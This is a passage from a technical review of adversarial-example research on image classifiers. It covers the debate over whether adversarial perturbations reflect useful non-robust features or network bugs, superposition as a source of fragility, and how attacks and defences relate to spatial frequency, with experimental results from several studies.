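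Goh's sum of fragile directions, which distinguished trucks from frogs, avoids this problem because he measured its usefulness on unmodified images, without any attack or second network. Real photographs therefore contain useful, fragile features. The D_det experiment makes it likely that deep networks use such features, but it cannot measure how much of the networks' vulnerability comes from them.

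## Adversarial examples that do not come from useful features

Some adversarial perturbations may reverse features that help to classify ordinary photographs, but others may exploit weaknesses that the network acquired by chance during training, without changing any pattern that predicts the label. Nakkiran calls these weaknesses bugs, and he built attacks that rely almost entirely on them.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

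Suppose a standard attack changes a photograph of a dog until a network returns "airplane". Airplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack probably makes the picture slightly bluer. Other networks have also learned to associate blue with airplanes, so the bluer picture will push them towards "airplane" too. Nakkiran wanted to remove this shared part of the perturbation and keep the rest.

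He trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each from new random weights. Then he changed the quantity that the attack minimises to

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten extra networks, t is the attacker's chosen class and y is the correct label. The first term is small when the attacked network returns the wrong class. The second is small when the other ten still return the right one. Extra blue lowers the first term but raises the second, so the search favours changes that affect f alone.

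Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained network that he had not used in the search. He also repeated the D_det experiment with the new perturbations, training a network on the perturbed images with their shifted labels.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Also fools a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
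| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack almost always fools the network it targets and hardly ever fools another. A network trained on images with its perturbations scores 2.5% against the true labels, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it learns the visible shapes and calls an airplane a "car". The perturbations evidently contained almost nothing it could use to learn the true classes.

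Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 33.4% to 7.8% for D_det and from 62.0% to 11.3% for D_rand.

These attacks needed a set of extra networks and a special penalty, which ordinary attacks do not have. They prove that adversarial examples without useful features exist close to almost every test image, but they do not show how often an ordinary attack finds one.

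### Fragility caused by wrong labels

Nakkiran's other counterexample uses artificial data, which he designed to have no non-robust features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to every pixel. One label in ten is wrong.

A simple robust classifier for this problem averages all the pixels and returns the sign of the result. Every pixel of a white image is at least 0.9, so an attacker who changes each pixel by less than 0.9 cannot make the average negative.

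Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

The difference comes from fitting the wrong labels. Any two white images differ by at most 0.2 in any pixel, yet the network has to return "white" for most of them and "black" for the mislabelled ones. Its output must therefore change steeply over short distances, which leaves other images close to a decision boundary as well. Both kinds of noise are necessary. The network could fit correct labels without such steep changes, and if there were no pixel noise, all white images would be identical, so no network could give them different labels.

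Engstrom and colleagues accepted both counterexamples. Their claim, they replied, was that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so a network with every bug removed would still be vulnerable. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and pointed to earlier proofs that overfitting and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces can produce adversarial examples. They noted that on Nakkiran's black and white images, ordinary training gives a robust network once the label noise or the overfitting is gone, which fits their view that the data matter.

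The reply is consistent with the evidence but makes a weaker claim than the title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" suggests. The reply does not establish how much of the vulnerability each cause explains.

### Two objections to the definition

Nakkiran did not use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature because he considers it vacuous. They define a feature as any function of the image. Nakkiran argued that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust feature with the same value on all the data. If so, every dataset has non-robust features, and one learns nothing about a dataset by finding them in it.

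His black and white images give an example. Let f be the sign of the average pixel. Let f′ equal f on any image whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of pure black or all within 0.1 of pure white, and −f on every other image. All the data lie within these ranges, so f and f′ agree on them and both have a usefulness of 0.8 (nine labels in ten are right). But among 3,072 noisy pixels, some will almost certainly lie within 0.01 of the edge of their range. An attacker can change the sign of f′ by pushing one of these pixels over the edge. Under this tiny attack, the robust usefulness of f stays at 0.8, while that of f′ drops to −1.

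No one would expect a network to learn f′, so an obvious fix is to count only functions that a given kind of network can learn. Non-robust features would then depend on both the data and the network, not on the data alone. Engstrom and colleagues came close to conceding this when they wrote that only certain architectures might be able to learn the problematic features.

Goh raised the other objection, which is that a mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one also meets the definition. The formula for linear features shows how. Take a robust feature with usefulness 0.8 and fragility 0.2, and a useless one with usefulness 0 and fragility 4, uncorrelated and with perpendicular weights. Add them and divide by √2 to bring the variance back to one. The mixture has

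ρ = 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57 and r = √(0.2² + 4²)/√2 ≈ 2.83.

With a budget of 0.5, the feature's robust usefulness is 0.57 − 0.5·2.83 ≈ −0.85. It is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the definition, although everything useful in it is robust.

The D_det result shows that networks do not rely only on mixtures like this. If they did, a network trained on D_det would have learned the useful part with the wrong sign and scored below chance.

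So the experiment separates two cases that the definition does not distinguish. Goh said it is an open problem to find a concise definition that does distinguish them, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed.

Interpretability research has had similar trouble defining a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rejected defining a feature as any function of the input, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. They preferred to define a feature as something that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

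### How many adversarial examples are bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the share of each kind of adversarial example. They reasoned that networks trained in the same way from different random weights tend to learn the same features, so an attack that changes such a feature should also change the other networks' answers, while an attack that uses a bug in one network should barely affect them.

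For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and averaged the class probabilities that these four return. They then computed a score for each successful adversarial example:

score = (distance between the average outputs for the original and the attacked image) / (typical distance between the average outputs for two clean images of the classes involved).

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If an attack changes a network's label for an image from "dog" to "cat", a score of 1 means that the other networks' outputs changed as much as they would between a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means that their outputs barely changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

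They attacked ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of PGD under various ℓ∞ budgets:

| Training | Budget | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.05 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
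| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |

The last three columns are shares of the successful attacks. For the ordinary network, bugs account for a quarter to nearly two thirds of the successes at the smallest budget, depending on the cutoff. At 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 studies use, they account for almost none. Bugs seem to need smaller changes than shared features do, but PGD changes the shared features once the budget is large enough. The adversarially trained network shows the same pattern at budgets several times larger.

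Adversarial examples that do not come from useful features are also easier to undo. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to attacked images, the same kinds of changes used in training. The classifier still gave ordinary PGD examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. For examples built with Nakkiran's method, it did so only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

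Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights shift a little, affected the two kinds differently. At a budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest ℓ2 change that altered the shared features averaged 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The experiment changed only the training method, so it is causal evidence that the two weaknesses can be treated separately.

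The score counts any weakness shared by five networks of one design as a feature of the data, even if the design or the training method causes it. Crawford and colleagues also warn that the two kinds probably form a continuum, and that the score would not work when repeated training runs produce very different networks.

### Whether non-robust features help without labels

The networks in these experiments all learned from labelled images. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful for other kinds of training. They argued that a pattern useful for only one kind of training is more like a shortcut than a truly useful feature.

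Li and colleagues used three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar activations for two altered versions of one image. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise. They then froze each network and used labels to train a linear classifier on its activations.

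They built one set of training images from the features of a robust network and another from those of an ordinary network, following Ilyas and colleagues. For each of four kinds of training, including supervised learning, they divided the accuracy obtained from each set by the accuracy obtained from ordinary photographs, then took the lowest ratio for each set. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. If ordinary photographs gave 80% accuracy, a ratio of 0.307 would mean about 25%.

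Non-robust features that are useful to one training method can be much less useful to others. Li and colleagues used a contrastive network to build a dataset of non-robust features, starting from random noise. Contrastive learning on this dataset gave 60.0% accuracy, but supervised learning gave only 18.7%, a diffusion model 13.7% and masked modelling 10.1%. Attacks also transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same.

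Li and colleagues' conclusion that non-robust features are not real features goes further than the evidence, at least under the definition at issue, which requires only a correlation with the label. A self-supervised network's main training uses no labels, so that training does not favour a faint pattern merely because it predicts a label. Each image in the non-robust set also still looks like its starting photograph, so a network that learns to reconstruct a picture of a frog with a faint "truck" pattern will mostly encode the frog.

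The transfer results are harder to dismiss. If attacks transferred between networks only because the data contain fragile features, the training method should matter less than it does. The fragile features a network learns evidently depend on its task as well as its images. This also narrows the meaning of the score from Crawford and colleagues, because "shared by other networks" there means shared by networks trained with the same labels and loss.

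### The robust training set under stronger attacks

Li and colleagues also retested the other main result of Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on a filtered set of images gives a partly robust network. They used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that is harder to resist than PGD alone.

Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a ResNet-18 trained on the robust set kept 18.9% accuracy. This is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD and a larger network, so the original figure was not mainly due to a weak attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 14.4% under PGD and 12.4% under AutoAttack. This budget allows larger perturbations, since changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.87.

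The result depended heavily on how the researchers altered the images during training. Adding flips and crops raised accuracy under the ℓ2 attack from 8.2% to 19.5%, although accuracy on clean images rose only from 77.8% to 81.8%. Training on the right images is therefore not enough to make a network robust. With self-supervised learning, the benefit of a robust set almost vanished, and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell as low as 0.23%.

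Li and colleagues inferred that vulnerability does not come from the data alone, and that robust features may not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues tested one possible explanation, which is that a network trained on the robust set learns robust features but remains vulnerable to bugs.

Under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network trained on the robust set had 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. But only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the first network scored below 0.10, so most were not bugs. These attacks changed features that other networks trained on the same set had also learned.

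Crawford and colleagues then used this network as the filter for another training set. Most of the new images still looked like their starting photographs, as they do when the filter is an ordinary fragile network. They concluded from the images' appearance that the network was again using non-robust features, which must have survived in the supposedly robust images.

### Fragile parts of robust features

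Non-robust features could survive the filter if they are parts of robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* describes two things a fragile feature might respond to: an artefact of the dataset unrelated to the object, or a small part of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The robust feature "dog" covers the whole animal, including its nose, so images that preserve this feature would also preserve the small part.

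To find out whether fragile features of the second type exist, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon trained networks on D_rand and D_det, so that they would rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images made with the same kind of filter as the robust training set, so that, as far as possible, only robust features predicted the label. If all fragile features were separate artefacts, the filter would have removed them, and the D_rand network should have performed at chance.

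The D_rand network scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on the filtered CIFAR-10 images, where guessing gives 10%. Some robust features leak into D_rand, so the D_det network provides a stricter test. It has learned to associate robust features with the wrong labels, so without entangled fragile features it should do worse than guessing, but it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives about 11%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%.

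The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but it understates the contribution of the fragile features because the wrongly learned shapes lower the score. The ImageNet result is clearer. Both results agree with Crawford and colleagues' later finding that filtered images still carry non-robust features. None of these tests determines what proportion of fragile features are parts of objects rather than artefacts.

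The same experiments complicate the explanation of why attacks transfer. Springer and colleagues computed targeted attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 2 against networks that they had adversarially trained to different degrees. Attacks on a network trained to resist changes of about 1/16 transferred far better than attacks on an ordinary network. Training for slight robustness seems to favour features that many networks share.

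This is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, because a feature that withstands a change of 1/16 can still be non-robust to a change of 2. But it means that a network's most fragile features are not the ones it has most in common with other networks.

### Superposition as a source of fragility

Another explanation for adversarial examples is based on how networks store features. Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. How far the activations extend in that direction is a single number, so it is also a feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

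A layer with n activations has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. If the network needs more features than that, it can use directions that are almost perpendicular, and in a high-dimensional space there are enormously many of these. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. The cost is interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates those whose directions overlap with it. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

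aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring feature directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. If one feature has strength 1, each absent neighbour gets a reading of 0.31. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero. This fails when both neighbours of an absent feature are present, because its reading is then 0.62. If features are independent and each is present 10% of the time, this happens by chance for about 1% of inputs, but an attacker can cause it deliberately.

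In a large network, the attacker has many more features to work with. If 100 features each overlap by 0.1 with a target feature, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the target. These small effects add up across features inside the network, just as they add up across pixels in the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, using small networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 activations and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features appeared in the data. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs.

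They also ran the reverse experiment and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training. Both experiments involved deliberate changes, so they support causation in each direction within these small networks. The evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition is cleaner, because the other experiment changed superposition by making features rarer, which also changes the data. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

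For real image classifiers, the evidence covers only how adversarial training affects superposition, not how superposition affects robustness. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with different perturbation budgets. The features in such a network can't be counted directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks have less superposition.

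This shows that adversarial training changes the reconstruction error, which is only an indirect sign of superposition. It does not show that superposition makes ResNet-18 fragile, and Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to test this by altering superposition in a real network. Their final observation is correlational. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images (351 against 126). Attacks that work through interference should have this effect, but other kinds of attack might have it too.

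### Testing interference in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, gave a more exact prediction of what such an attack should look like. Their artificial task supplies evidence for each of k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network first compresses the input through a matrix W into m activations, then computes one weighted sum of these per class. If the weights for classes i and j are wᵢ and wⱼ, the ℓ2 attack that best moves the answer from i to j is proportional to

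Wᵀ(wⱼ − wᵢ).

When class directions overlap, this attack changes the evidence for unrelated classes too. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula gives, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

Stevinson and colleagues then removed the superposition by setting m equal to k. In 1,000 attempts they found no adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With m fixed, adding classes steadily lowered accuracy under attack. These results are direct evidence that interference causes vulnerability in this task.

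Results on this task also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. Networks with different random starting weights arranged their class directions differently when the inputs were independent, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated across all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. In this account, the data still determine which attacks transfer by shaping the interference, but no pattern in the input has to be fragile in itself.

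For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer of m activations before the final layer and measured how closely an attack's effects on the other classes matched the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with m = 2 and 0.16 with m = 10. Without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79.

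The researchers set the layer's width and the weight decay, so the experiment shows that these affect the pattern of attacks. The match between attacks and overlaps is a correlation, and it does not measure how much of the network's vulnerability the overlaps cause. At m = 10, where the layer has room for all ten classes, attacks still succeeded and the overlaps predicted little about them. Interference between features in earlier layers might explain those attacks, but this experiment examined only the final layer. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but do not claim that it is necessary.

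Superposition also suggests another explanation for the D_det results. Gorton and Lewis propose that a network can learn the true classes from the perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. A perturbation that looks like noise could then consist of faint traces of many ordinary features, which the attacked network stores in overlapping directions. Gorton and Lewis did not test this explanation in their experiments.

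## Where non-robust features lie in an image: coarse shape and fine detail

The work on superposition is about how a network stores features, not which patterns in a photograph are fragile. It is a common oversimplification that robust features are broad shapes and non-robust features are fine detail too faint for people to see. If this were true, pooling should be a good defence, because merging neighbouring pixels removes mostly fine detail.

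### Spatial frequency and filters

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies across an image. Take a row of eight pixels on the 0-to-255 scale:

59, 61, 59, 61, 19, 21, 19, 21

It is the sum of a coarse row and a fine one:

60, 60, 60, 60, 20, 20, 20, 20

−1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1

The fine row alternates at every pixel, which is the highest frequency possible in a row of pixels. A low-pass filter that removes only this frequency returns the coarse row, and a high-pass filter that keeps only this frequency returns the fine row.

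Suppose both rows predict the label, the coarse one by which half is brighter and the fine one by whether it starts with −1 or +1. An attacker can reverse the fine pattern by changing every pixel by 2, but must change every pixel by 40 to swap the two halves. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, only the fine pattern is non-robust.

Goh's formula for linear features leads to the same expectation for photographs. A feature is fragile if the data vary little along its direction, and photographs vary much less at high frequencies than at low ones. But the formula does not cover deep networks, which can react strongly to a small change at any frequency.

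Coarse shape and low frequency are also not quite the same. The sharp edge in the middle of the coarse row requires two waves, one with one cycle per row and one with three. A stricter low-pass filter would remove the three-cycle wave and blur the edge.

The Fourier transform splits a whole image into a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own direction, frequency and strength. Frequency is often given in cycles per image, the number of light-dark pairs of stripes that fit across the image. A filter sets the strengths of the unwanted waves to zero and adds up the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 strengths per colour channel, and a low-pass filter with a bandwidth of 15 keeps those of the 15 × 15 = 225 lowest-frequency waves.

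### Label information that people cannot see

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested how well networks can predict an image's label from its low or high spatial frequencies alone. They trained ResNet-50 networks on strongly filtered ImageNet photographs and tested them on photographs filtered the same way.

With a strong high-pass filter, the networks still reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. The remaining detail was so faint that the researchers had to rescale it to make it visible. Fine detail therefore contains a lot of label information that people do not notice. Yin and colleagues thought these features were probably related to those that networks had learned from Ilyas and colleagues' perturbed images.

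The experiment does not prove that connection. A network that sees only fine detail has to use it, while an ordinary network can also use coarse shape, and the researchers did not attack the networks trained on filtered images. With strong low-pass filtering, accuracy stayed above 30% even when the photographs looked like simple blobs of colour. So low frequencies also contain useful patterns that a person would not recognise.

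### How a Fourier sensitivity map is made

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images. If U is a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1, the altered image is

x + r·v·U,

where v sets the size of the change and r is +1 or −1 at random. They added the wave to each colour channel independently, measured the network's error rate on the altered images, and recorded it as the colour of one point on a map. Repeating this for every wave fills in the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre and the highest at the edges.

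On CIFAR-10, the map shows the error averaged over 1,000 test images when the added wave has an ℓ2 norm of 4. That norm is eight times the usual attack budget of 0.5, but the wave does not depend on the image or on the network's gradients. The map therefore measures sensitivity to a fairly large, untargeted change.

Of the three networks compared, the ordinary one made many errors when images were perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network much more resistant to high-frequency perturbations, but slightly less resistant than the ordinary network to those at the very lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, noise training produced the same trade-off. It has this effect because equal noise at all frequencies obscures faint detail more than strong, coarse patterns.

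A test with random noise confirmed the pattern. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies (a bandwidth of 3), but the other two did far better when the noise contained only high frequencies.

### What noise training and adversarial training lose

The loss at low frequencies also shows up with more realistic changes, such as those in CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies. Fog adds a smooth haze, which is mostly low-frequency. Lowering the contrast shrinks all the variation in an image proportionally, so most of the change is at low frequencies, where most of the variation is.

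Yin and colleagues measured these accuracies, averaged over the five levels:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter before the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% |

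Noise training lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog but by less than 3 on clean images, so most of the loss is specific to fog. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog by 17 points, but about half of that drop is a general loss, since accuracy on clean images also fell by 9 points. On low-contrast images, adversarial training lowered accuracy by only 5 points on average.

Accuracy losses under severe corruption are much larger than the averages, according to the level-by-level results in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In the heaviest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% with adversarial training and to 38.0% with noise training. At the lowest contrast, it fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise training.

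A network that has learned to ignore fine detail must rely more on coarse patterns, so its accuracy falls when those change. But frequency alone does not predict every result. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at each frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves but worse at classifying foggy images. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary network. Fog evidently differs from this noise in ways that average strength at each frequency does not capture.

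Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images have so much of their content at low frequencies. In their filtering experiments, removing low frequencies reduced accuracy much faster than removing high ones.

A network can become more robust to random high-frequency corruptions without becoming less robust to low-frequency ones. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, averaged 86% accuracy across all the corruptions, compared with 77% for ordinary training. On fog, a low-frequency corruption, it reached 94.6%, also better than ordinary training. These results do not measure resistance to attack.

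### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Attacks change low frequencies as well as high ones, so non-robust features can't all be high-frequency. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies. They look high-frequency only in comparison with photographs, which are concentrated at low frequencies. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, like photographs.

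Removing fine detail does not necessarily make a network robust, even when a perturbation contains a lot of it. The sensitivity map shows that an ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every frequency, so an attacker can use the frequencies that a filter keeps. For this reason, Yin and colleagues do not expect JPEG compression to stop a determined attacker, although several groups had proposed it as a defence because it removes fine detail.

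Guo, Frank and Weinberger had already demonstrated successful attacks of this kind in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018). Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested whether such attacks work well merely because they have fewer directions to search in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). They compared attacks that used the same number of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, keeping from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 wave strengths on ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. The low-frequency attacks always did best, so the smaller search space does not explain their advantage.

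Sharma and colleagues also tested the top four defences from a 2017 competition. Each defence processed the image before passing it to a set of classifiers. For the test, they put each processing step in front of a single adversarially trained network. One step was a trained denoiser, and another was a smoothing filter that takes the median of neighbouring pixels. They computed the perturbations against the network alone. Even so, the four steps added almost no protection against low-frequency perturbations, which left the defended networks roughly as vulnerable as an undefended one.

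Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker against an ordinary network. These particular defences were therefore weak against low-frequency changes, but ordinary networks are not generally most vulnerable to them. At the budget of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations, although the photographs remained recognisable. An ℓ∞ budget does not guarantee that a change is invisible, because a smooth change can be easier to see than speckle of the same size.

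On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.9% of clean images and 54.6% under an unrestricted attack. When Sharma and colleagues allowed only the lowest 4 × 4 frequencies, about 1.6% of the total, the network misclassified 26.5%. Even a very smooth perturbation doubled the error rate, but most of the attack's strength came from higher frequencies.

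### Differences between datasets

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) mainly examines the contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It measures how strongly a network's output responds to each frequency in a perturbation, then runs PGD attacks restricted to single frequencies.

Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the vulnerability towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, ordinary networks responded most to low and middle frequencies. Adversarial training made these networks more resistant across the spectrum, but they still responded more to low and middle frequencies than to high ones. The pattern was the same for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and persisted when the ImageNet pictures were shrunk, so image size does not explain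 it.

The effect of removing frequencies from training images also depended on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies from the training images, then tested the networks on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Networks can evidently learn much more from fine detail alone on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets, which may be why the shortcut seemed convincing in early studies that used CIFAR-10.

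Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their ℓ∞ attacks on single frequencies are not strictly limited to the chosen frequencies. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each PGD step keeps only the sign of the change at each pixel, which turns a smooth wave into a pattern with abrupt jumps that also contains higher frequencies. The measured responses showed the difference between the datasets under ℓ2 attacks too, so the evidence for it does not come only from the single-frequency attacks.

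### Differences between architectures

Maiya and colleagues attributed the differences to the dataset alone, but they tested only two architectures, both convolutional. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, included vision transformers and found differences within a single dataset. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, then passed them through low-pass filters of increasing bandwidth.

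Convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images with nearly the same accuracy when given only the lowest frequencies. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to 0%. The attack thus depended on middle and high frequencies. Vision transformers were less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones even at low and middle frequencies.

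The peak accuracy of 40% is far below the accuracy of these networks on clean, unfiltered images. It is also an optimistic estimate of what filtering can do, because Chen and colleagues computed the attacks without accounting for the filter. Their suggestion that filtering can effectively reduce vulnerability therefore applies at most to attackers who do not expect a filter.

Other studies also find that the frequencies involved vary by dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 networks were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while Tiny ImageNet networks were sensitive mainly to low ones. It concluded that this sensitivity depends on both the dataset and the network's own bias toward certain frequencies. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), an ordinary vision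 transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but still relied heavily on middle frequencies.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a different kind of system from image classifiers, but attacks on them also work at both low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 79% of the time at low frequencies and 82% at high ones.

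### Changing the frequencies a network uses

These measurements don't show whether using high frequencies makes a network fragile or whether fragile networks merely tend to use them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with ImageNet networks from earlier work, whose training had pushed them to match brain activity recorded from people looking at pictures. These networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones, and the researchers asked whether a change in the frequencies the networks use explains why.

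Across these networks and their controls, the more robust ones tended to have a smaller share of their adversarial perturbations in the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles per image (rank correlation −0.81). They tended to have a larger share below 3.5 cycles (0.87) and in a middle band from 28 to 56 cycles (0.98). Earlier work had found this middle band critical for human object recognition.

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they moved the stripes of every wave outside the chosen band to random positions, so that only the chosen band still showed the object properly. They confirmed from the perturbation spectra that the networks had shifted towards the chosen bands.

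Favouring the middle band made networks less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98, and so did favouring the middle and low bands together. Favouring only low frequencies improved robustness modestly at most, although it changed the networks' use of frequencies much more than matching brain activity had. The band a network uses therefore has some effect, but it does not explain most of the difference between fragile and robust networks, and a network can still learn fragile features from coarse patterns.

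Shao and colleagues also report that perturbations against all their ImageNet networks had more power at higher frequencies, which seems to conflict with the low and middle frequencies that Maiya and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from how Shao and colleagues measured power. They added up the power of all waves with the same frequency, whatever their direction, and there are more such waves at high frequencies than at low ones. The total would therefore rise with frequency even if every wave had equal power.

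### How far the shortcut holds

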